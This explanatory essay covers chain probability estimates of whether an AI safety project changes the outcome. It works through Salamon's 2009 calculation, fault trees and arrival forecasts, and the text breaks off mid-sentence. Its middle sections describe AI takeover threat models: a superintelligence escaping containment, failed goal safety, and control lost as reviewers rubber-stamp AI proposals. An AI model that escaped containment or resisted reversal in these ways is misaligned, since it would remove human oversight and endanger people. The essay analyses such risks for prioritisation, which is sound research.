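# Estimating whether an AI safety project will change the outcome: chains of probabilities and the value of learning more

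## What the calculation is and what goes into it

A chain estimate is an estimate of an outcome's probability, made by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. People use chain estimates in AI safety, the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, mostly because they have no better method. A charity that hands out bed nets can count the nets and the children who fell ill, but an AI safety project aims to prevent a single event that has never happened. With no record of past successes and failures to consult, people have to estimate the probability of each step and combine them.

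The parts are usually the answers to four questions:

- A: Will someone build advanced AI at all?
- B: If so, will it cause a catastrophe unless people put safeguards in place? (Safeguards here are whatever technical or institutional measures would prevent the catastrophe.)
- C: If it would, will people manage to put working safeguards in place?
- D: If they do, will this particular project have made the difference?

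Each question is a link in the chain. A donor, or someone weighing a job offer, assigns a probability to each link and multiplies the four probabilities together.

### The rule that joins the links

Multiplying is correct only if each probability takes the earlier links for granted. The rule is

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

"P(B given A)" is a conditional probability, the probability of B assuming that A has happened. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), which is the share of A-cases in which B also happens. Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the rule for two links. Treating "A and B" as a single event and repeating the step with C, then D, gives the full rule. The rule holds for any events, so the links need not be independent.

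Drawing two aces from a pack of cards shows why the conditions matter. The chance that the first card is an ace is 4 in 52. If it is, the chance that the second is also an ace is 3 in 51, so the chance of two aces is 4/52 × 3/51, or 1 in 221. Someone who forgot the condition and used 4/52 twice would get 1 in 169. That error is small, but a similar one about AI can be large, because a world in which someone has built a dangerous AI may differ from today's in how alarmed people are, how much money they spend on safeguards and how much time they have left.

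### The 2009 calculation

Anna Salamon gave an early public example at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of technology held in New York. She was then a new researcher at the Singularity Institute, a charity that has since become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Her four numbers appear in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong whose writer took them from the talk in order to extend them:

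- an 80% chance that someone eventually builds AI, before humanity dies out in some other way;
- an 80% chance that AI without safeguards kills us;
- a 40% chance that we manage safeguards;
- a 30% chance that current work is what saves us.

The running product goes 0.8, 0.64, 0.256, 0.0768. The final figure is 7.7%, though people who wrote about the talk gave it as 7%.

Salamon had set out some of the reasoning earlier, when she opened the Summit. She declined to predict when such AI would arrive from Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) and admitted that nobody knew the year. In *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she argued that a very capable system would rearrange its surroundings to suit its goals, whatever those were, and that most rearrangements of people and their environment would kill the people. She was more hopeful about safeguards. She said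 nobody has to predict every possible mind, just as a bridge builder doesn't have to predict every possible bridge. It would be enough to design one mind that reliably does what people want, though the designers would have to get it right the first time. These arguments do not by themselves yield 0.8 or 0.4. If anything, her case for harm, taken at face value, supports a number closer to 1, since she thought practically any powerful intelligence would destroy us unless someone had designed it not to. The 80% presumably leaves room for the argument to be wrong.

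Each of her numbers is a point estimate, a single value without a range around it. Each is also a degree of belief, because there are no past arrivals of AI in which to count the bad ones. A degree of belief still affects which bets a person should accept. Someone who is 80% sure of something should be willing to stake three dollars to win one on it, and someone who is 50% sure should not. So one reader of the LessWrong post seems to have gone too far in complaining that a statement like "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" was "entirely devoid of content". But the number doesn't show how much evidence supports it, and an 80% based on years of study looks the same as one based on nothing.

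In the talk, Salamon advised writing the estimate down explicitly, even if it is inaccurate, and then not trusting it too much. She also advised redoing the calculation more carefully if the rough version suggests that the stakes may be high.

### What the product is a probability of

A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal about technology and society, covered the talk live and took the 7% for the risk from AI, guessing that Salamon meant a 7 percent chance of the world ending. It is an easy mistake to make with a number that arrives at the end of a quick slide. The product is the probability that AI arrives, would have killed us, and does not because of current work. The same four links also fix the probability of every other way things could go, on the assumption that safeguards work whenever people manage them:

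| What happens | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds advanced AI | 0.2 | 20% |
| AI arrives and is harmless even without safeguards | 0.8 × 0.2 | 16% |
| AI arrives, people fail to manage safeguards, and it kills us | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 38.4% |
| Safeguards save us, and would have done so without current work | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 17.9% |
| Safeguards save us because of current work | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 7.7% |

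The risk of catastrophe on Salamon's numbers is about 38%, five times the product the reporter wrote down. The two can move in opposite directions. If the chance of managing safeguards rises from 40% to 80%, the risk falls to about 13% while the product doubles to 15.4%. A reader who saw only the product might think the outlook had worsened.

The last two rows differ in what economists and charity evaluators call the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with a project and what would have happened without it. Without current work, the 7.7% in the bottom row would move to the row where AI kills us, raising it to 46%. The 17.9% would stay where it is, because in those futures somebody else would have produced the safeguards anyway. The chain needs its fourth link because a project can contribute to safeguards that work and still have a counterfactual effect near zero if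 others would have done the same job in time.

Small changes of wording can invalidate the calculation. The LessWrong writer gave Salamon's second link as the probability "that AI will kill us", and a commenter pointed out that her own phrase had been about AI *without safeguards*. If AI does kill us, then safeguards have failed, so it makes no sense to give a 40% chance of managing them on the condition that we are dead. With the words restored, the second link is the probability that AI would kill us if there were no safeguards, and the next link can be the probability that someone supplies them. Another reader complained that he didn't know what the post's final percentage was supposed to measure. The writer answered that Salamon's 7% was the chance that the Singularity Institute's current work would save the world, but he had quoted the link as only "current work", which could equally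 mean everyone's.

### From a probability to lives and dollars

People compare a small chance of a very large benefit with a near-certain small one by using expected value, which is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Salamon took the number of lives at stake to be about 7 billion, roughly the population of the world. A 7.7% chance of saving 7 billion lives has an expected value of about 540 million lives. In the calculation, current work saves either everyone or no one, so 540 million would be the average over many such gambles, not the number of people anyone expects to be saved.

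The 7 billion is also an input that someone has to choose. It leaves out everyone who might be born later, though Salamon had mentioned humanity's potential descendants in her opening talk, alongside the 6.7 billion people then alive. Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, written by an attendee, agreed with her conclusion but said she had left out a large item, the value that future AIs' existence might have for the AIs themselves. Including either group would change the value at stake but not the 7.7%.

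Salamon then told the audience, "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives," according to a transcription that a reader posted in the discussion of a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011). She gave the same figure for half a day of a person's time. The funding figure comes to about eight lives per dollar, a claim that people disputed for years.

Saving 540 million lives at a rate of 800 lives per $100 implies a total cost of about $67 million. If half a day of work costs $100, a year of 250 working days costs $50,000, so $67 million would buy about 1,340 years of work. In its summer 2011 appeal, the Institute hoped to raise $250,000, including matched donations. The $67 million total looks more like the cost of a whole field's effort over a long period than the budget of one small charity.

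That matters to a donor, because dividing the total benefit by the total cost gives the average effect of a dollar. The marginal effect, which is the effect of adding one more dollar to the existing funding, may be much larger or smaller. One participant in the LessWrong discussion most wanted to know how much difference his own possible actions could make on the margin.

### Acting and finding out

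The archive of MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists Salamon's talk as "How much it matters to know what matters: A back of the envelope calculation". An attendee from the Foresight Institute described it as being about how much time a person should spend thinking about what to think about. Salamon complained that people make large commitments with very little inquiry beforehand. Her example, as The New Atlantis relayed it, was a student who spends four years in medical school because the role of doctor appeals to her, without having done basic research into how salaries compare.

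A chain estimate can therefore help with two decisions. The first is whether the project is worth doing, which depends on whether its expected benefit exceeds both its cost and what the same money or working life would achieve elsewhere. The second is whether it is worth finding out more before choosing. Salamon wanted her audience both to think "damn hard" about the benefits and risks and to fund the work.

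The two can easily come apart. A project may look splendid on the present numbers while further study is pointless, because no plausible finding would change the decision. Or the present numbers may leave two options nearly level, with a great deal riding on which is better, and then the sensible next step is to investigate. Knowledge has value for a decision only in so far as it might lead someone to decide differently. (Working out how much it is worth takes a method of its own.)

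The LessWrong post, for example, considers that AI might turn out to be "clean", built on a few concepts that people can reason about mathematically, or "messy", more like a product of evolution. It gives the clean case a 20% chance and keeps Salamon's four links for it, which makes 1.4%. It gives the messy case a 60% chance and uses new links of 0.7, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, which multiply to about 3%, or 1.8% after weighting. (Without the rounding, the last figure is 2.0%.) These results are nearly useless as a guide to action, because they are close and the post expresses little confidence in either. But it also says that the right action in one case would be harmful in the other, since promoting clean AI and discouraging all work on messy AI would leave the world unprepared if AI turned out messy. It concludes that the most valuable thing to get is more information about which case is real.

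A commenter objected that the two kinds of research hardly interfere with each other. He thought work on the wrong kind of AI would fail, and might give the other side useful ideas. If he was right, a donor could support both, and learning which kind of AI is coming would be worth much less. The disagreement here was about whether the options really conflicted, not about the probabilities, and the value of the information depended on it.

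The value of learning more also depends on how much evidence supports the estimates. Askell (2017), in *The Moral Value of Information*, a talk on choosing between ways of doing good, argued that we often underestimate what new information is worth, and that beliefs based on little evidence have "low resilience", meaning that new evidence would easily shift them. Suppose that two donors both assign a probability of 0.3 to the last link in Salamon's chain. One has studied the records of dozens of similar projects, and the other has guessed. Both get 7.7% for the whole chain. A month of asking around might move the guesser's 0.3 down to 0.05 or up to 0.6, which would change the result to 1.3% or 15.4%. The same month would probably leave the first donor's estimate about where it started.

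## Defining the outcome and the links of the chain

Two people can answer Salamon's four questions with very different numbers and still expect the same future. One may take "kills us" to mean that everyone dies, and the other that a billion people die. Their figures can't be compared until they agree on the outcome, a date, and a baseline scenario.

### Which catastrophe

Salamon multiplied her probability by the whole population of the world, so she evidently had extinction in mind. Other definitions of catastrophe require fewer deaths. Baum and Barrett (2018) collected several in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*. One, from 1999, requires the deaths of at least a quarter of humanity. Another, from 2008, puts the minimum somewhere between ten thousand and ten million deaths. California's SB 53, which obliges developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety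 frameworks, covers risks of events causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. A quarter of today's 8 billion people is 2 billion, which is 40 million times SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths.

Baum and Barrett regard the numerical thresholds as arbitrary. They care more about whether humanity afterwards dies out, survives in a permanently reduced state, or recovers. They count a permanent collapse as a loss nearly as large as extinction, which a count of deaths alone would miss. Observers could count the dead within a few years, but they might need centuries to learn whether a collapse was permanent. A practical compromise is to end the chain at something observable, such as the death of nine people in ten by 2060, and to estimate the chance of recovery separately.

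"Loss of control" is vaguer. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found that some researchers use the phrase for a permanent end to human oversight and others for temporary deviations from intended behaviour. An AI that ignored its operator for an afternoon would count under the second usage. For AI agents working inside the company that built them, they define control as lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. An auditor could test part of this definition by ordering a reversal and timing it.

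Defining the outcome also requires deciding whether losing control of AI is itself a catastrophe. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) assumed that it is not, but acknowledged that people could contest this. By their definition, a world takeover by a superintelligence that treated everyone well would not be a catastrophe, although a donor who cares about human self-government would consider it a total one. A chain estimate can use either definition, as long as every link refers to the same outcome.

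### By what date, compared with what

The first link in Salamon's chain is that AI arrives eventually, with no deadline. Adding a deadline can make the probability far lower. If AI had a constant 3% chance of arriving each year, it would have a 26% chance of arriving within ten years and a 78% chance within fifty. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore give very different estimates because they had different deadlines in mind.

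The deadline has to apply to the whole chain, so Salamon's third link has to mean safeguards that arrive in time. It makes no sense to multiply the chance that AI arrives by 2040 by the chance that people ever develop safeguards, because safeguards developed in 2045 would be no use against an AI that killed everyone in 2040.

A baseline is also necessary, because a project's effect is a difference between two futures. Baum and Barrett write the effect per unit of cost as

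(P(catastrophe without the action) − P(catastrophe with it)) ÷ cost of the action.

On Salamon's numbers, the top line is 46.1% − 38.4%, or 7.7 percentage points. "Without the action" still needs to be defined. It could mean that current work stops and everyone involved leaves the field, or that they take their skills and money to a similar project. The second baseline would usually make the difference smaller.

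*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same idea to cyberattacks. It first estimates the harm from attackers who make little or no use of AI, then how much AI adds. But Jackson and colleagues point out that as attackers come to use AI routinely, it gets harder to observe what an attack without it would look like. A baseline that was easy to measure a few years ago may now be partly hypothetical.

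Salamon's phrase "without safeguards" also leaves a baseline unstated, because it doesn't specify whether the testing that companies do for commercial reasons counts as a safeguard. If it does, a world without safeguards has no testing at all, so disaster is more likely in it, but people are also more likely to manage at least some safeguards. Using one reading for one link and the other reading for the next would include the testing in both links or in neither.

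### What "AI arrives" can mean

The first link might refer to any of several systems described in the literature. Barrett and Baum define a superintelligence as an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They also describe a *seed AI*, which can improve its own software or hardware and so start a series of ever more capable systems. A seed AI might match people at everything, or be a specialist that is worse than people at most things but very good at programming and AI research. The specialist could arrive years before a superintelligence, or a superintelligence might never follow.

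The definition of the first link also affects the probability of the second. Suppose Salamon's first 0.8 is the chance that an AI arrives that outperforms people at nearly everything, and the second 0.8 is the chance that such an AI would kill us without safeguards. The chance of both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Now suppose someone redefines the first link to include any AI that is better than people at AI research, and raises its probability to 0.95. If only the more capable systems are deadly, the chance of a deadly one is still 0.64, so the second link must fall to 0.64 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.67. Someone who leaves the second link at 0.8 gets 0.76 instead, and the final product rises from 7.7% to 9.1% only because the wording changed.

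Too narrow a definition causes the opposite error. If the first link requires full superintelligence and has a probability of 0.5, the product of the first two links can't exceed 0.5, even if every superintelligence would be deadly. The remaining 0.14 of the danger comes from systems that don't meet the definition, so the calculation leaves it out even though no one has argued that it isn't there.

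### Is the link required?

The way to test a link is to assume that it is false and try to describe how the outcome could happen anyway. If there is a credible way, the link is only one route to the outcome, and the full probability is

P(outcome) = P(link) × P(outcome given the link) + P(no link) × P(outcome given no link).

A chain estimate contains only the first of these two terms. The result is then too low, unless the second term is zero.

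Whole brain emulation, for example, means building an AI by copying a human brain into a computer. Barrett and Baum divide it into three steps: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital description, and running that description as a simulation. All three steps are necessary for emulation, but not for a seed AI if one can be reached another way. If each step had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of a seed AI by emulation would be 12.5%. If there were also an independent 30% chance of reaching a seed AI some other way, the chance of getting one at all would be 1 − (0.875 × 0.7), or about 39%.

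Whether a link is required depends on the outcome at the end of the chain. The link "people manage safeguards" is required for current work to save us, but we could survive without it, because AI might never arrive or might be harmless.

### Event trees and fault trees

Risk engineers draw such structures as two main kinds of tree. An *event tree* starts from an initiating event and branches forward wherever something could go more than one way. Salamon's chain is one path through an event tree, and the table of five possible futures in the previous section lists the ends of all the tree's branches. The branches cover every case and never overlap, so their probabilities must add up to 100%, which lets the estimator check the arithmetic.

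A *fault tree* runs backward. Its author puts the disaster at the top, as the "top event", and asks what would have to go wrong to produce it, then what would have to go wrong to produce *that*, and so on down. Logic gates join the levels. Under an AND gate, every item below must happen, and the probabilities multiply as they do in a chain. Under an OR gate, any one item is enough:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

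The subtraction keeps the cases in which both happen from counting twice.

Engineers first used both kinds of tree on a large scale in a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, as Jackson and colleagues recount. An event tree is useful for working out where a sequence you already have in mind leads. A fault tree is better for finding routes to failure that nobody had thought of, because building one requires asking at each level what else could cause the same failure.

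### The Barrett and Baum model

Barrett and Baum's model, which a journal published in 2017, is a fault tree for AI. At the top is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. Beneath it, two things must both be true. The superintelligence has gained enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and it uses that advantage unsafely. Beneath those are six conditions, again all required:

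- it is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself;
- people create a seed AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Several of these divide further. A seed AI can come from a new design, whole brain emulation, or another source. New designs include an all-round AI, a specialist in self-improvement, and a partial copy of the brain. Containment covers both limits on the AI's growth and barriers around a finished superintelligence. Growth might be fast or slow, and might come from more hardware, better hardware or better software. Containment by barriers can fail because nobody put them up or because the AI escapes.

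The branch for safe goals is the largest. People might try to prove mathematically that the goals are safe, train the AI towards safety as it grows, or try something else. Each approach can fail in five ways: nobody attempts it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure can occur before or during the AI's growth, so the branch has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 items at the bottom.

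Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on their tree because they judged many of the values too uncertain to fill in without much more research. This is in keeping with the policy in GCRI's *Risk & Decision Analysis* of quantifying only where there is a sufficiently rigorous basis. The tree still shows that Salamon's 40% for safeguards covers at least two protections, containment and safe goals, either of which would be enough to prevent the catastrophe. If containment works 20% of the time, and safe goals work in 25% of the cases where containment has failed, both fail in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of cases, leaving her 40%. A donor to a project that works only on containment should therefore not treat the whole 40% as the part that the project can affect.

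The model also shows how much depends on the gates. For some safety measures, Barrett and Baum could not tell whether people would need all of them or just one, so they drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?". It joins failures of four measures: giving the AI safe goals, keeping those goals stable, leaving the AI open to training, and anything else that designers build in. If each failed independently half the time, all four would fail 6% of the time and at least one would fail 94% of the time. Experts could agree perfectly on the four probabilities and still be a factor of fifteen apart. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each reading of the gate a probability of its own. (Their text on containment slips between the two gates. One sentence has it failing if growth limits *or* later barriers fail, and the next describes the AI growing *and* then not being contained. By their own definition of containment,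 it should be "and".)

Finally, they attach possible interventions to the points in the tree where each would act. For instance, review boards for risky research might do more about AI modelled on the brain, which could need large dedicated projects, than about AI that emerges from a network like the internet. Someone judging an AI safety project could likewise ask which points in the tree it would change.

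### What later work added

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) extends a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah that laid out the main disagreements about AI risk. The result is a map of hypotheses covering arguments from analogy, routes to high-level machine intelligence, the speed of progress, the effects of safety research, and the ways control could be lost. The map includes possibilities outside Barrett and Baum's tree, such as high-level intelligence spread over many systems that don't act as agents. The project's team also put the map into software that accepts probability estimates.

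The main advantage of a map over a plain tree is that one disputed claim can feed into several later ones. For example, Barrett and Baum note that a seed AI that arrives early might grow more slowly and be easier to contain, but that people would have had less time to design safe goals for it. In a simple chain, the estimator has to remember to adjust both links when the arrival date changes. On a map, two people who disagree about the final number can trace the disagreement to the claim that causes it.

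Researchers in 2025 and 2026 tried to adapt engineers' risk assessment to AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, trace pathways both forward from what a system can do and backward from the harm. They ask assessors for broad bands of likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, because there are no failure records from which to calculate an exact figure. They also warn that an ordinary fault tree assumes known parts that fail in known ways. An engineer can list the transformers and breakers in a power grid, but a neural network can't be divided into known parts like that, and an AI may find ways to cause harm that nobody included in the tree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general procedure, which is to set out the ways things could fail in event trees and fault trees, then assign a probability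 to each step.

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on which kind of diagram suits which kind of AI risk. They also observed that many model results are lower bounds, because the models cover only some of the possible scenarios. This is the required-link problem on the scale of a whole field. A lower bound can help compare two safety measures, but it can't show that a system is safe.

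Carlucci and colleagues raise the deeper objection that the procedure fails for loss of control at every stage, because there is no established way to divide it into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of what AI systems are inclined to do remain immature. The lack of past cases affects every link in Salamon's chain too. Dividing loss of control into steps is hard because event trees and fault trees assume an identifiable trigger, and control might be lost gradually as reviewers get used to approving whatever the AI proposes. A chain can only partly solve this, by using states at fixed dates instead of events. For example, one link could be "By 2035, the company can no longer reverse its AI's changes within a day", which someone could check even if the company lost that ability gradually.

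### Two scenarios that don't add up

When people disagree about what kind of AI is coming, a single chain has to average over very different worlds. The clean and messy scenarios in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* each have a chain of their own instead:

| | Clean AI | Messy AI |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is the true one | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| AI arrives | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| It would kill us without safeguards | 0.8 | 0.8 |
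| People manage safeguards | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Current work makes the difference | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| The post's own figure | 1.4% | 1.8% |

The post's figures are lower because its writer rounded before weighting.

The two products describe different projects, so their sum is not a 3.5% chance that current work saves the world. The clean column describes work like the Singularity Institute's. For the messy column, the writer asks readers to assume a similar institute for messy AI but notes that none exists, so the 2.0% applies to a hypothetical project. Because the scenarios exclude each other, adding the products would be correct if the same work produced both benefits.

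For a real project, the calculation needs that project's effect in each scenario, and the effect can be negative. For work on clean AI it is

0.2 × 7.7 points − 0.6 × *h*,

where *h* is the number of percentage points by which the work raises the risk of catastrophe if AI turns out to be messy. The writer feared such a rise. The two terms cancel when *h* is about 2.6. On the post's own links, the risk in the messy scenario is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 39.2%, so a rise to 41.8% would wipe out the whole benefit. If the commenter who thought that the two kinds of research hardly interfere was right, *h* is close to zero and the 1.5% stands.

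The scenarios' weights add up to only 80%. The writer found the other 20% too varied to say much about, and anyone who adds the two columns treats the project's effect there as zero. The outcome also changes between the columns. For messy AI, the writer widened "kill us" to include a future in which competition forces people to give up their humanity. That future may well be worth preventing, but the 7 billion lives in Salamon's calculation don't measure the value of preventing it.

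### How many links

There is no correct number of links, but four is a reasonable start. A link is worth splitting when different evidence bears on its parts, or when the project would affect one part and not the other. Containment and safe goals are worth separating for both reasons. Dividing "people manage safeguards" into thirty kinds of failure would not help a donor who has no evidence about any of them.

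Extra links are costly. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form 10 pairs that might be related and ten parameters form 45. By the same count, Barrett and Baum's thirty items form 435. Most modellers just assume that the parameters are independent, which is rarely justified: an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Conditional probabilities avoid that assumption in principle, but then the estimator has to judge the tenth link while imagining a world in which nine others have already happened. The workshop's participants doubted that fine detail was worth having when the data were so poor, and warned that it could give a false sense of accuracy. (Splitting can also bias the answer downwards.)

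Some signs of a badly drawn chain show up before anyone has estimated a number:

- Nobody can say in one sentence what the product is the probability of.
- Two informed people, looking back after the deadline, could still disagree about whether a link had come true.
- A link contradicts an earlier one.
- The estimator would give a link the same number whether or not the earlier links had happened, and can't explain why they make no difference.
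- There is no branch for "something else".
- The project doesn't appear in any link, or it appears only in the last one although it would also affect others. A project that speeds up AI research in order to study its safety, for example, changes the first link as well.

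## Estimating arrival and failure without safeguards

Estimates for the arrival link come from surveys of researchers, panels of forecasters, prediction platforms and models that extend a trend. The current estimates for when AI will be able to do most of what people do range from 2027 to 2098. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about how fast AI is improving, but a surprising amount comes from how the questions are worded.

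### Current forecasts of arrival

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. In September 2026 it released its fourth round, which used answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. But when AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2098.

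The two answers seem inconsistent. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply could do every job, so the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later. AI Impacts says the reason for such a large gap is unclear, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. An estimator could use the same survey to defend an arrival link of 0.5 by 2042 or one far below that. The survey also drew replies from only about one in ten of the 19,874 addresses, and it probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names.

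The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, runs a standing panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026 for an AI system that is on sale, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

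The 50% by 2050 applies only within the 80%. Multiplying the two gives overall probabilities of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because both inputs are medians.

Prediction platforms such as Metaculus let anyone make forecasts and score them for accuracy. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that they cover only a small sample of general-interest questions, and he distrusts their resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether an event counts as having happened. Those rules define "arrival" on a platform, even if the question's title suggests something else, so anyone who uses a platform's forecast date should read them first.

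The best-known trend models come from the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It forecasts two milestones. The first, a *superhuman AI researcher*, arrives roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI. The second, a *top-expert-dominating AI*, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the first milestone in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance of the second before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

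| Source | When people answered | What arrives | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work | 80% by 2100; about 40% by 2050 |
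| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

### How much of the gap is definition

With a loose enough definition, AI has already arrived. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers on "artificial general intelligence", defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said it exists now and 3.9% said nobody can build it. Someone in the first group would give the arrival link a probability of 1, but might still agree with FRI's experts about every system on the market, because FRI's definition is much more demanding.

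Different definitions don't explain the gap between FRI's panel and the AI Futures Project, though. If anything, they should produce the opposite gap, since beating top experts is harder than beating the 90th-percentile professional. FRI's cost limit and its requirement that most of the panel agree might add some years, but hardly decades. The rest of the gap is a real disagreement about the pace of progress, made larger by the six months between the two sets of answers.

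In those six months METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to work inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, though they would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

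Anthropic redacted the most important data from the report as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't check how well the data supports the conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google to argue that real work is much messier than benchmarks. He says the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend models predict. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable figures, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied.

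The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed a good deal within a year, and may well change again, in either direction. Its *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

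However, forecasters who predict later dates have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. These results are a reason to raise the panel's estimate of 20% by 2039, but not to adopt the earliest forecast. If changing the arrival link from 0.3 to 0.8 completely changes a chain's result, the estimator should show both results.

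### Why the link needs a date

A single deadline for the whole chain isn't enough, because a project that finishes after AI has arrived has no effect. The arrival link for a particular project is

P(AI arrives by the end of the period) − P(AI arrives before the project delivers).

Suppose a research programme will deliver in 2039. On FRI's figures, there is an 80% chance that AI arrives by 2100 and a 20% chance that it arrives before the programme is ready, so there is a 60% chance that it arrives in between. Replacing Salamon's 0.8 with 0.6 lowers the product from 7.7% to 5.8%.

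The AI Futures Project's forecast has a much larger effect. Suppose a donor takes the middle of its range, a 50% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, and keeps 80% as the chance that AI ever arrives. A project that delivers at the start of 2028 then has an arrival link of 0.3, and the product is 2.9%. So news that AI is coming sooner can make a slow project less valuable while making the danger more pressing. A project that delivers in three months loses almost nothing. If a slow project will produce some useful results early, the donor can estimate the early and late results separately.

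A project's deadline is the last moment at which its results could still make a difference, which may not be the day AI arrives under any definition. A new training method, for instance, has to be ready before a company trains the dangerous system. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until AI takes over AI research, the time until a "point of no return" (after which human decisions no longer change how things turn out), and the time until everyone is dead. Mowshowitz also warns against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and against plans that have no fallback if the crucial events take longer.

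The 50% estimate for arrival before 2028 assumes that nobody slows development down. If a donor thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent arrival before then, the overall chance of arrival is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. But the donor might also count an agreed slowdown among the safeguards in the third link. Using the same slowdown both to lower the arrival probability and to raise the safeguards probability would count it twice.

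### Counting safeguards twice

The same mistake is much more common in the second link. Salamon's 0.8 is the probability that AI would kill us *if nobody put safeguards in place*. Almost every published probability of AI catastrophe is instead for the world the forecasters expect, where companies test their systems, governments pass laws and thousands of people work on safety. Using one of those probabilities for the second link is like estimating how many houses would burn down without a fire brigade by counting the ones that burn down in a town that has one.

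Call the chance of arrival *a*, the chance of failure without safeguards *f*, and the chance that people manage safeguards *s*. If safeguards always work when people manage them, the total risk *R* is

R = a × f × (1 − s).

A published figure is an estimate of *R*, but the second link of the chain uses *f*, which is R ÷ (a × (1 − s)).

The best-known value of *R* comes from the AI Impacts survey. Asked for the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, researchers gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median in the 2023 round was 5%. Suppose a donor puts the 10% into the running example in place of Salamon's second 0.8. The product becomes

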